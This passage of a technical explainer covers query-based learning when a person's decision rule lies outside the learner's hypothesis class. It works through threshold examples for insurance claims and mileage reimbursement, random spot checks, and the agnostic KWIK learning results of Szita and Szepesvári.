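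The designer doesn't know w and has to guess a lower limit for it. The paper suggests either choosing a very small value, which takes more queries, or lowering the value slowly, for example as 1/√t in round t. On that schedule, a manager whose rule has a weight of one in a million is covered only after a trillion rounds. No value is low enough if her rule has no prior weight, either because it isn't in the class or because she changes it over time.

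### When the class leaves the person out

A learner that considers fewer rules is more likely to leave out the manager's rule. Suppose the learner in the earlier example with eight claim sizes considers only threshold rules. The manager flags sizes 6 and above, but she also flags size 2 because a known fraudster always claims that amount.

If the sizes arrive in the order 5, 7, 6, 2, the learner asks about the first three and gets the answers "no", "yes" and "yes". Only threshold 6 fits these answers, so the learner wrongly answers "no" for size 2 without asking, and it repeats this mistake every time size 2 comes up.

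The result is worse if size 2 comes first. The manager's "yes" leaves only thresholds 1 and 2, so the learner asks about size 1, gets a "no" and settles on threshold 2. Its region of disagreement is now empty, so it stops asking after two queries. It is wrong about three of the eight sizes, because it flags sizes 3, 4 and 5, which the manager would pass.

A class that allows one exception to each threshold contains the manager's rule. A learner that uses this class and sees sizes in the order 5, 7, 6, 2, 3 asks about all five, and then knows her answers for the remaining three. The two extra queries matter little here, but if there were 1,000 sizes in an unfavorable order and the manager made no exceptions, the learner would have to ask about nearly every size to rule out an exception.

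Random checks can reveal that the class is wrong. If the learner also asks about a random one in 100 of the claims it feels sure about, it makes 99 mistakes on claims of size 2, on average, before a check uncovers one. This average is the same however rare those claims are, but the mistakes take longer to accumulate when the claims are rarer. The manager's answer to that check contradicts every surviving rule, which leaves the version space empty, and CAL doesn't specify what to do then.

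*Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the target to lie outside the class, as long as some rule in the class is within a known distance D of it in every situation. The learner's answers then only have to be accurate to within a multiple of D, plus a tolerance ε.

For N rules and answers without noise, a simple method keeps the error within 2D. The learner discards a rule only when its prediction differs from an answer by more than D, so the rule closest to the manager is never discarded. If the highest and lowest predictions of the remaining rules differ by more than 2D, the learner asks. The answer can't be within D of both, so each query removes at least one rule, and the learner makes at most N − 1 queries. If they differ by 2D or less, the learner predicts the midpoint, which is within D of the closest rule's prediction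 and therefore within 2D of the manager's answer.

Suppose a manager reimburses car travel at 50 cents per kilometer, rounded to whole dollars, and the learner's class contains the exact rates of 40, 50 and 60 cents. She pays 2 dollars for a trip of 3 kilometers, but the three rates predict 1.20, 1.50 and 1.80 dollars, so a learner that demands exact agreement would discard its whole class. With D = 50 cents, the learner predicts 1.50 dollars without asking, because the three predictions differ by at most 60 cents. For a trip of 20 kilometers the predictions are 8, 10 and 12 dollars, so it asks, and her answer of 10 dollars leaves only the correct rate.

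Szita and Szepesvári found that learning under this relaxation can be much slower than in the standard KWIK setting, even for simple problems. The relaxation also helps only with people who stay close to the class on every input. For any threshold, the manager who flags size 2 gives the opposite answer on at least one size, so D is 1, and a guarantee to within 2D permits any answer.
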